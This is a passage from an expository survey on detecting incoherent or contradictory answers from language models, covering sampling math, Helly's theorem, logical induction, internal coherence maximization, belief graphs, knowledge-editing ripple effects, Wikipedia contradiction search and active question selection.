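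The compactness theorem guarantees that any contradiction in a set of first-order statements, even an infinite set, is already present in some finite part of it, but the theorem doesn't limit the size of that part. (First-order logic is the standard formal language of mathematics.) No general limit exists, because adding people to the handshake puzzle makes its smallest contradiction as large as anyone likes. The theorem doesn't help an examiner with a finite list of questions, because the full list is itself a finite part. It also fails for ordinary language. "The universe contains finitely many stars" contradicts the endless list "more than one star", "more than two stars" and so on, yet it is compatible with any finite part of that list. First-order logic avoids this problem only because it cannot express "finitely many".

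### The cost of searching

A million questions form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. At a thousand checks per second, checking every pair would take 16 years, and checking every triple would take about five million years.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* describes the same growth in terms of traders who may bet on at most k statements at a time. For a fixed k, the work of ruling out a guaranteed profit grows as a power of the number of statements. Without a limit on k, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The paper predicts that training against traders limited to k statements will make a model coherent only on patterns up to that size. In its first training experiment, however, the improvement carried over to a larger, untrained pattern in every run. This result is hard to interpret because in half of the runs the model had collapsed into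 uninformative answers.

Andrews and Sarkar avoid the limit on k by testing all the answers at once, but this requires listing every possible combination of outcomes. A stock with four possible ranges of return has 4 outcomes over one day, 256 over four days and about 10¹⁸ over thirty. They also held the number of questions fixed and varied only how closely the questions were related. Answers to more closely related questions were more incoherent, so the extra violations they found in larger sets were not just a result of asking more questions.

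When nobody can check everything, the obvious alternative is to check at random. Suppose each random check has probability ε of revealing a violation, independently of the others. One check finds nothing with probability 1 − ε, and m checks all find nothing with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance of seeing at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If each independent check has probability ε of revealing a violation, the probability that m checks reveal at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. This reaches 0.95 when m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε), which is close to 3/ε when ε is small. If one check in 10,000 reveals a violation, the examiner needs about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing one.

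Fluri and colleagues found similarly rare violations in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. They used positions with only one legal move. Because the player has no choice, the program should evaluate the position the same way before and after the move. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Gap between the two evaluations | Share of 400,000 positions | Random checks for a 95% chance of seeing one |
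|---|---|---|
| Over 0.05 | 6.3% | 47 |
| Over 0.1 | 0.4% | About 750 |
| Over 0.25 | 0.05% | About 6,000 |
| Over 0.5 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The worst errors, which an examiner most wants to find, are also the rarest here. When Fluri and colleagues swapped the two players' positions, which should also make no difference, they found no gap above 0.75 in 400,000 checks. By the same formula, the true rate of such gaps could still be about 7 in a million.

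The number of checks needed depends on ε, the chance that a single check exposes a contradiction, and ε depends on how widely a wrong answer conflicts with other answers. Suppose one of a model's million answers is wrong and contradicts 100 of the rest. If an examiner already suspects that answer and compares it with others at random, ε is 1 in 10,000 and the examiner needs 30,000 comparisons. If the examiner doesn't know which answer to suspect and draws random pairs, ε falls to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the number of comparisons rises to 15 billion. In the handshake puzzle, ε is zero for groups of up to 100 answers, so no number of random checks of that size will find the contradiction.

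A language model can also judge a whole set of claims at once. He and colleagues gave models sets of roughly 30 claims and asked for the largest consistent subset. The models often threw out far too much. On one dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept. It kept 97% when He and colleagues had it judge a series of smaller groups, chosen to narrow down each conflict before anything was deleted. For a conflict of k claims among N, this takes a number of judgements roughly proportional to k log N, which is far smaller than the number of possible groups. But every contradiction planted in that dataset was between two claims, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would notice a contradiction that arises only when fifty claims are combined.

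### When small checks are enough

Comparing answers two at a time is enough to detect any contradiction when each answer gives a range for the same number, such as the year a bridge opened. If every two ranges overlap, then some year lies in all of them. This is because the range that starts latest overlaps the range that ends earliest, so the latest start is no later than the earliest end. Every range therefore contains the years from the latest start to the earliest end.

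Helly's theorem extends this to several unknown numbers. A set of points is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. By the theorem, if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has more than d members, and every d + 1 of them share a point, then a single point lies in all of them. For two unknown numbers, checking every triple is therefore enough.

Helly's theorem also applies to forecasts. A coherent forecaster needs only three numbers to answer Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions about a stock's return, since the probabilities of the four ranges total 100%. Each answer confines those three numbers to a convex set. Any contradiction among the 14 answers must therefore appear in some group of four or fewer, so checking all 1,001 groups of four would find it.

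This works because many answers concern few unknowns. The answers in the height loop are also convex constraints, but n people have n unknown heights, so the theorem requires checking groups of n + 1 answers, which saves no work. The handshake answers aren't convex, because nothing lies halfway between shaking hands and not shaking hands.

Small checks can also be enough because of the way groups of questions overlap. Heng draws on a theorem from database research by Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis. Suppose several groups of questions share some members, and any two groups allow the same combinations of answers to the questions they share. If the overlaps form a tree, with no loops, then some set of answers satisfies every group. With a loop, this can fail. For example, the overlaps form a tree when a planner hands work to a programmer, who hands it to a tester. They form a loop when three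 teams each share an interface with the other two. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) notes that the same problem arises in quantum mechanics, where local measurements can agree with one another but have no single explanation that covers them all. *Set Intersection and Consistency in Constraint Networks* (2011) collects other cases in which the form of the constraints makes local checks sufficient.

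Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a case in which three answers at a time are enough even when the number of possible questions is astronomical. Their linearity test, from *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990), can be described with a row of n switches. A function f takes a setting of the switches and returns 0 or 1. It is linear if there is some fixed group of switches such that f returns 1 exactly when an odd number of them are on. For two settings x and y, let x + y be the setting in which a switch is on if it is on in just one of the two. A linear function always satisfies

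f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), where again 1 + 1 = 0.

The test picks x and y at random, gets the three values and checks the equation. Bellare and colleagues proved in 1996 that if f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of the settings, the check fails with probability at least δ. By the sampling formula, about 300 checks have a 95% chance of detecting any function that is at least 1% away from linear. This number is the same for 10 switches (1,024 settings) and 100 switches (about 10³⁰ settings).

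For example, let f return 1 only when the first two switches are both on. The linear function that always returns 0 disagrees with f on a quarter of the settings, and no linear function comes closer. The function f fails a random check three times in eight, so seven checks are enough for a 95% chance of catching the contradiction.

The linearity test and the random equations both involve odd and even sums, but three answers are enough for the test, while 400 are too few for the random equations. In the random system, each unknown appears in about six equations, so a contradiction can run through a very long series of equations without showing up in any small part. In the linearity test, each setting forms a triple with every other setting, so violations cannot be rare if the function is far from linear. The test can still miss isolated errors. If f is wrong on one setting out of 10³⁰, it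 will almost certainly pass, even though that may be the setting someone needs.

Real questions probably vary a great deal in how many related questions would expose a wrong answer. A model that put Paris in Germany would contradict itself on thousands of questions about trains, laws and maps. If it gave the wrong melting point for an obscure compound, only a few questions might reveal the error, and the examiner would need to know some chemistry to think of them.

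### Logical induction

Every method so far requires someone to decide which checks to run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure that instead runs every efficient search for incoherence. In it, a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day, while a slow process proves theorems one by one. As in the earlier betting market, the probabilities are prices, and a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true.

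A trader is any program that reads the prices and places orders each day, and whose running time grows at most polynomially with the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses under these assignments stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

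Suppose the reasoner prices one statement at 20 cents and another at 30 cents, and a theorem shows that at least one of them is true. A trader who buys ten shares of each pays $5 and holds shares worth at least $10, even if nobody ever learns which statement is true. If the reasoner kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever, so a logical inductor must eventually stop offering them.

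Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices. Their algorithm admits one more trader each day from a list of all the traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines their orders into those of a single firm. It then looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders' orders have to change smoothly as prices change, so a trader who buys a share at a low price and sells it at a high price must do neither at some price in between.

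A logical inductor's prices are perfectly coherent in the limit. The inductor also learns some patterns long before anyone proves them. For example, a slow program might return 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although there is no general proof of this. The claim that it does so on input n is easy to write down, but running the program to verify it may take years. The inductor's price for the nth such claim on day n still approaches $1 as n grows.

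This guarantee doesn't cover any particular day. Exploitation means unlimited profit, so a reasoner can offer contradictory prices a thousand times, lose money each time, and still be a logical inductor as long as the losses eventually stop. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose there were a formula for the day after which a provable statement's price stays above any chosen level short of $1. One could then test whether a statement is provable by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a day on which the price is lower than the formula allows. One of the searches would always succeed, because Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1. This would be a general method for deciding what is provable, which the undecidability of the halting problem rules out.

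They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and has no method for selecting what to reason about next. An examiner who can ask only a few hundred questions has to make that choice before each one.

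## Inferring from a model's own predictions which answers belong together

Nobody can write a rule for every subject, but a language model has learned many connections between answers from its training text. An examiner can use these connections by treating two questions as related for a particular model if showing it the answer to one changes its prediction of the answer to the other.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 30% of people put mayonnaise on burgers and the same 30% dip their fries in it. Neither habit logically implies the other, but a good predictor raises the probability that a person dips fries in mayonnaise from 30% to 100% given that the person puts it on burgers.

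In the same example, 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% dip fries in ketchup, so mayonnaise isn't the best guess for either food. But the probability of mayonnaise on both is 30%, while the probability of mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries is only 17.5%. Choosing the most probable answer to each question separately can therefore miss the most probable combination.

### Internal coherence maximization

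*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) applies this idea to thousands of claims at once, using a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM labels each claim true or false without using any correct labels. The predictions come from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant.

ICM looks for the labels with the highest score. For claims x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, the score is

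α × (sum over i of log P(yᵢ given xᵢ and all the other claims with their labels)) − (number of contradictions).

ICM computes the mutual predictability of the labels by hiding each label in turn, showing the model all the other claims with their labels, and taking the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It then adds up these logarithms. The total is close to zero if every label is easy to guess from the others, and far below zero if the labels follow no pattern that the model recognises.

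Labels are also easy to guess when they are all the same, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions. The penalty still relies on hand-written rules, but they are very simple, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. Claim 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and claim 2 is the reverse. Claim 3 is that hacking unit tests (rigging the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and claim 4 is the reverse. In each pair, one claim must be true and the other false. The table adds invented probabilities and sets α to 50, Wen and colleagues' starting value. Their formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

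| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | 50 × sum of logarithms | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 4 | −25.1 |

The labels False, True, True, False score worst because they favour honesty but also rigged tests. The labels True, False, True, False consistently favour harmfulness, and they fail to score best only because the model has learned what "harmless" means.

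Only the penalty keeps the all-True labels from tying for first place, and it is small. If the model gave each of those labels a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.90, they would score −20.7 and rank first. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so they added a separate repair step.

Trying every possible set of labels is infeasible, since 1,000 claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. ICM searches step by step instead:

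1. Give a few randomly chosen claims (typically eight) random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that share a rule with a labelled one get about 100 times the usual weight.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every allowed combination of labels for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
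5. Keep the changes if the overall score has risen. If it has fallen by d, keep them with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise undo them. Then return to step 2.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early so that it doesn't get stuck. The "temperature" T starts at 10, which gives a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5. After a thousand rounds, T is about 1.3 and the chance is 2%.

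Suppose the random start wrongly labels claim 1 True. Claim 2 is then likely to come up soon, and the model may label it True. The repair step compares True–False with False–True and picks False–True, which corrects the label for claim 1. Without this step, the search might have rejected the correct label for claim 2 because it contradicted the wrong label for claim 1.

### Results against correct labels and crowd labels

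Wen and colleagues labelled between 2,000 and 2,600 examples for each of three tasks, trained the model on those labels and tested it on new examples. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the other two.

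| Task | Accuracy after training on ICM's labels | On labels from GPT-4o | On human or correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (crowd labels) |

For Alpaca, each training label came from one person, while each test label came from a majority vote of four. The model therefore learned more about the majority view from ICM's labels than from individual people's labels.

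ICM also did well at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Its accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 80.5% using correct labels and about 60% for human judges. It did no better than chance on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible, in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM can recover a distinction only if it is already salient to the model, and nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favours the sun.

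Wen, Ankner and colleagues add in a shorter account, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that the method can't handle long inputs because the labelled examples have to fit into one prompt. A later variant avoids this by training the model on most of the examples and having it predict labels for the rest. They used that variant to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

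### Which ingredients matter

Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of their success. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested this claim by building simpler methods that don't calculate mutual predictability. They measured how much of the gap each method closed between a model's accuracy with no examples in its prompt and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples.

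Examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Even wrongly labelled examples make the task and the answer format clearer to the model. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought accuracy to within a point of the accuracy with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct ones.

The best simple method combined two parts of ICM. It used bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims and then uses them as examples when it labels others, and it enforced the logical rules after each round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained the model on the labels instead of putting them in the prompt, the method closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap.

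The connections between answers may still matter, because in bootstrapping the model chooses each label in light of earlier ones, which tends to make the labels mutually predictable. But the explicit score adds little on these tasks and takes a lot of compute. Each round needs a new prediction for every claim labelled so far, so doubling the number of claims takes about four times the work. With the score, labelling 256 claims took hours on four Nvidia H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

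Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA experiment. Its consistency rule used the correct labels. Any two answers to a question that were both really true, or both really false, had to get the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule forced the model to accept or reject all four together, so recognising one obvious mistake was enough to get the rest right. The 90.9% in the table is therefore weaker evidence than the GSM8K result. (Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule in their own tests for comparison.)

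They had trouble reproducing ICM as well. With the original code and settings, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. Someone without correct labels to measure accuracy against wouldn't know when to stop the search.

The simple methods also fell behind correct labels on larger datasets. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy by around ten points with correct labels, but usually didn't raise it at all with labels from the simple methods. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size. In all of these datasets, no other feature was more salient to the model than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found no method that worked reliably without such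 favourable conditions.

Mutual predictability can also, in principle, give an unlikely set of answers the same score as a much likelier one. Suppose one person in a hundred puts vinegar on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. Each answer makes the other certain, so vinegar on both gets a perfect score of zero. Mayonnaise on both gets the same score, although it is 30 times as likely. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by maximising the joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The first answer then has to be plausible without support from the others. They prove an accuracy guarantee for a version that also uses some correct labels, but the guarantee is only as good as the pretrained model's approximation to the truth.

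For an examiner, the main limitation of all these methods is that someone has to supply the questions. ICM can detect a connection between two claims on its list, but it can't add claims to the list. In the drug trial from the first section, the predicted effect size would help test the recommended number of patients only if someone had already included it. The score also doesn't show which claims are connected, because each prediction depends on all the other labels at once.

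### Asking a model for its reasons

An examiner can find new questions by asking a model why its answer is true. For example, if a model recommends a sample of 200 patients, its explanation might include an expected effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and the examiner could then ask about the effect separately. Researchers developed this approach between 2021 and 2023 by building belief graphs, in which the points are statements and the links are rules.

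In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) supplied the statements and rules themselves. They asked a model 12,525 yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. The 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", came mostly from an existing database and were filtered by hand. A solver then flipped some answers to minimize the total penalty for breaking rules and overruling confident answers.

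The system also used the rules to choose which earlier answers to show the model before a new question. It picked the three answers that would conflict most strongly with a yes or a no. For example, the model said swallows have gills, but answered correctly after a reminder that a swallow is not a fish.

The original model accepted nearly every true statement, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Adding the solver and the reminders raised its F1 score, which combines these two measures, from about 69% to about 87%. The solver could also introduce errors. It changed a correct answer to "a rat is a cat" because rats catch mice and have tails, and many weak rules together outweighed one strong one.

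*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) replaced the supplied statements with ones that the model wrote. The method starts from a claim, such as that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*, and has the model complete both "True, because" and "False, because". One explanation might be that Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. The method then treats each explanation as a new claim and asks the model for reasons for and against it. It stops expanding an explanation when the model accepts it and rejects its negation, or the reverse, which suggests that the model's answer is settled.

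One way to weigh a link in the resulting tree is to compare how likely the model is to write an explanation E after each answer:

weight = P(E after "False") / (P(E after "False") + P(E after "True")).

If the model is three times as likely to mention *Star Trek* after "False" as after "True", the weight is 0.75. As at the start of this section, the explanation and the answer are related to the extent that one changes the probability of the other. In their main experiments, however, Jung and colleagues used a separate small model to classify whether one statement implied or contradicted another. A solver then found the most consistent set of true and false labels.

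With GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 60.3% to 85.2% on CREAK, a set of commonsense claims about well-known people and things. Asking the model to reason step by step gave only 64.8%. The trees were small, with at most 18 explanations, because the number can double or more at each level.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, which builds much larger graphs. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, REFLEX asks the model for statements that would together imply the answer. It then asks the model whether each statement is true and whether the statements imply the answer. It repeats this for the new statements and their negations. The graphs averaged more than 350 statements per question.

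In one example, the model predicted that both giraffes and spiders give birth to live young, with higher confidence for spiders. The graph included the model's other answers about mammals, and the solver rejected the claim about spiders. Across three datasets, the answers satisfied about 96% of the applicable rules, up from 86–88%. Accuracy barely changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one dataset, from 74.0% to 75.0% on another, and from 80.2% to 80.0% on the third.

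Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked a needed rule. For example, the system concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung because the model never generated the fact that people have two. Prompting for reasons finds only the connections that the model happens to generate. In another 30% or so, the model held a false belief and the graph contained too little evidence to overturn it.

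### Changing one answer to see which others move

Researchers can also change one of a model's answers and observe which others change with it. Knowledge editing changes an answer by adjusting the model's parameters. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use "ripple effects" for the other facts that should change as a result. For example, if an edit makes a model answer that Rome is in France, the model should also answer that the Colosseum is in France.

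The RippleEdits benchmark contains about 5,000 edits with six kinds of test. One edit, for example, gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What the edited model should say |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
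| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Models often failed these tests. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that editing methods usually changed the target answer more than 90% of the time, but struggled to get even half of the ripple effects right on the easiest test. Cohen and colleagues got better results by stating the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the model's parameters. An examiner who wants to know which answers depend on which may therefore learn more from prompts than from edits.

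Qin and colleagues looked for a way to predict which answers would move. For each parameter in a model, one can calculate how much a small increase would raise the probability of a given answer. The list of these numbers is the answer's gradient. They compared the gradients of two answers by the cosine of the angle between them:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(gradient for x, gradient for y).

In a model with two parameters, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of zero. If an edit moves the parameters a small distance along the gradient for x, the probability of y changes roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, so it rises if the gradients point in similar directions and stays about the same if they are at right angles. Real edits are larger and don't follow the gradient exactly, but the correlation between GradSim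 and success on ripple effects was as high as 0.85.

GradSim measures whether two answers change together, which can differ from whether they should. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar, so raising the probability of one raised the probability of the other. An edited model might also answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. In a bilingual model, an edit in one language often had no effect on the same question in the other, and GradSim was close to zero.

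Edits can also change answers that have no logical connection to the target. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) reports severe effects on 16.51% of unrelated facts, even with one of the best editing methods of the time. An examiner who assumed that the changed answers were the related ones would get many false alarms and would miss real connections, such as translations, where the answer did not change.

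RippleEdits is still in use, but its scores are easy to misread because it tests ripple effects only for edits that successfully changed the target answer. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 cases counted towards each score, depending on the model and method, so two scores may describe quite different sets of edits. The tests also cover only facts within two steps of the edit, and people had to write the templates and logical rules for each type of relation.

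### Searching a large corpus for conflicting passages

When the answers already exist as text, an examiner can search the text for conflicting passages. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, did this for the English Wikipedia. One article implied that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, when it was created. A table in another article dated the title 23 years earlier. Someone looking for contradictions has to keep searching after finding a passage that supports the 1515 date, where an ordinary fact-checker could stop.

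The CLAIRE system starts from a single short fact. A language model searches Wikipedia for relevant passages, reads them and chooses the next search, for up to ten steps. It can also look up the difference between two people with the same name or get an explanation of a technical term. At the end, it gives a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that something in Wikipedia contradicts the fact.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed a contradiction for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. This is a minimum, since CLAIRE can miss contradictions. With 99% confidence, the rate of contradictions it can find across Wikipedia is between 1.6% and 5.0%, which would mean tens of millions of contradicted facts. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and chatbots.

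Nearly half of the flags were false alarms. CLAIRE often confused people or things with the same name, and it sometimes reported a conflict between a rounded number and an exact one, or between figures from different years. On a harder test set, it gave a contradicted fact a higher score than an uncontradicted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

CLAIRE may also be missing the less obvious contradictions. More than half of the contradictions in the dataset that Semnani and colleagues built with it were about numbers, and 23% involved numbers that differed by one. Only 2.7% were logical contradictions that a reader had to infer. Such cases may be rare, but a search for similar passages is also more likely to find two dates for the same event than two statements that conflict only when combined with a third. It is also impossible to prove that a fact has no contradiction.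 People read only about 21 passages on average for each fact they marked as consistent in the dataset.

An examiner can build a corpus from a language model's own answers. Kassner and colleagues suggested in *BeliefBank* that a system could store these answers and retrieve the relevant ones whenever a new question arrives. This might have caught a mistake they saw in a real conversation, where a model said that oxygen is colourless, plants produce oxygen, and the gas plants produce is green. But retrieval can compare only answers the model has already given, so it would find a conflict in the drug trial only if someone had already asked about the size of the effect.

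## Choosing the next question by what it is expected to reveal

An examiner who can ask a model only a few hundred questions must choose which ones to ask. Computer scientists study a similar choice, which they call "active learning". Typically, someone has a large pool of unlabelled examples, such as a million emails, but can afford to have people label only a few hundred as spam or not spam. A program picks an email, gets its label, updates its predictions and picks the next. For an examiner, the pool is a list of possible related questions, and the label is the model's answer.

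### Rules for picking a question

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the example whose label is hardest to predict. If a spam filter gives one email a 98% chance of being spam and another a 55% chance, uncertainty sampling requests the label for the second. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who use active learning, lists three common versions, which measure uncertainty by the probability of the most likely label, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, or the entropy of all the labels. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. With only two possible labels, all three versions rank the examples in the same order.

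Query by committee uses several models and picks the example on which they disagree most. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025), for instance, uses a committee of ten models to predict learning curves and measures disagreement by how much their predictions vary. An examiner could have several language models predict the answer to each follow-up question, then ask the question on which their predictions differ most.

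Both rules can waste questions on answers that are unpredictable but irrelevant. Expected information gain avoids this by measuring what an answer would reveal about something specific. Let θ be the unknown fact, x a question, y its answer and H the entropy. Then

EIG(x) = H(θ) − (average over y of H(θ given y)) = H(y) − (average over θ of H(y given θ)).

The first form is the expected drop in uncertainty about θ. The second always gives the same number and is often easier to calculate. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with 20 Questions, a game in which a player identifies a secret person or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. In the paper's example, the player already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century.

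| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the player knew who it was | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Uncertainty sampling would rate the last two questions almost equally. But the answer to the question about metal would reveal almost nothing about who the secret person is, because even someone who knew it was Barack Obama could only guess at his taste in metal.

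### When the aim is to find a contradiction

Exposing a wrong answer is a different aim from learning labels. Suppose one follow-up has a 50% chance of contradicting the model's answer and another has a 90% chance. The first result is harder to predict, so learning it provides one bit of information, compared with 0.47 bits for the second. An examiner who wants to expose a wrong answer should still ask the second, because it is more likely to produce a contradiction.

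Researchers call this kind of problem active search. In *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018), the score is simply the number of targets found within the budget. In a consistency check, the targets are violations. Since questions differ in cost and violations differ in seriousness, a natural way to rank questions is by

(chance of a violation × its expected size) / cost.

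The table gives three follow-up questions for the model that recommended a drug trial with 200 patients. The costs and chances are invented, and all violations count as equally serious.

| Follow-up | Cost | Chance of exposing an error | Chance per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Ask how large an effect the model expects | 2 | 12% | 6% |
| Ask for a simulation of the trial and check it | 20 | 40% | 2% |

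The examiner should ask about the effect size first, then request the simulation, and reword the question last. If the chances are independent, this order uses the fewest units on average, 20.1, before an error turns up or the list runs out. Starting with the simulation would use 21.7. The order changes if the simulation tends to expose errors four times as serious, because its score then rises from 2 to 8. A tight limit on units can also change the order. With exactly 20 units available, the simulation has a 40% chance of finding an error, while the other two questions together have only a 13% chance.

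This formula should use the chance of a real violation, not a false alarm. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, account for this by multiplying the rate at which an alteration changes a model's answers by the similarity between the original and altered texts. In their illustration, light misspelling changes 33% of answers with a similarity of 0.87, for a score of 0.29. Garbling the text changes 68% of answers, but the similarity is only 0.11, so it scores 0.07.

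Counting violations also rewards an examiner for exposing the same mistake repeatedly. *ProbeLLM* (2026) instead aims to find as many different kinds of recurring failure as possible within a fixed budget.

Always asking the question most likely to expose an error can be a poor strategy. Suppose a pool covers ten topics with ten questions each, the model gets every question in one topic wrong, and the examiner can ask eleven questions. If an extra question would reliably reveal the bad topic without exposing an error itself, the examiner could ask it first and then expose ten errors. An examiner who looks only one step ahead would never ask it, and would find 6.4 errors on average. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) proves that the advantage of looking further ahead has no upper limit. But the number of possible outcomes to consider grows exponentially with the number of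 steps, so in practice examiners have to approximate.

### Narrowing down a contradiction by bisection

Sometimes each answer shows where to look next. Suppose a model forecasts that 9,000 people will have climbed Mount Everest by day 0, and 8,900 by day 1,024. The total can't fall, so at least one forecast is wrong. To find where the forecasts go wrong, the examiner asks about day 512, the midpoint.

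An answer below 9,000 contradicts the forecast for day 0, so the examiner keeps the first half. An answer of 9,000 or more contradicts the forecast for day 1,024, so the examiner keeps the second half. Either way, the contradictory forecasts are now 512 days apart. The next question halves the gap to 256 days, and the tenth question leaves two consecutive days whose forecasts contradict each other. Asking about every day between day 0 and day 1,024 would take 1,023 questions.

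Where the fall occurs can help explain the error. If it comes at the turn of a year, for example, the model may be using a different source for each year.

Bisection has three weaknesses. It needs a contradictory pair to start from, so it can't find a dip in the middle if the forecast for day 1,024 is higher than for day 0. The contradiction may shrink at each step. A fall of 100 climbers spread evenly over 1,024 days is about a tenth of a climber per day, which is too small to distinguish from the random variation in a model's answers. That variation can also send the search into the wrong half. The method therefore works best when the forecasts drop suddenly.

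### Experiments with language models

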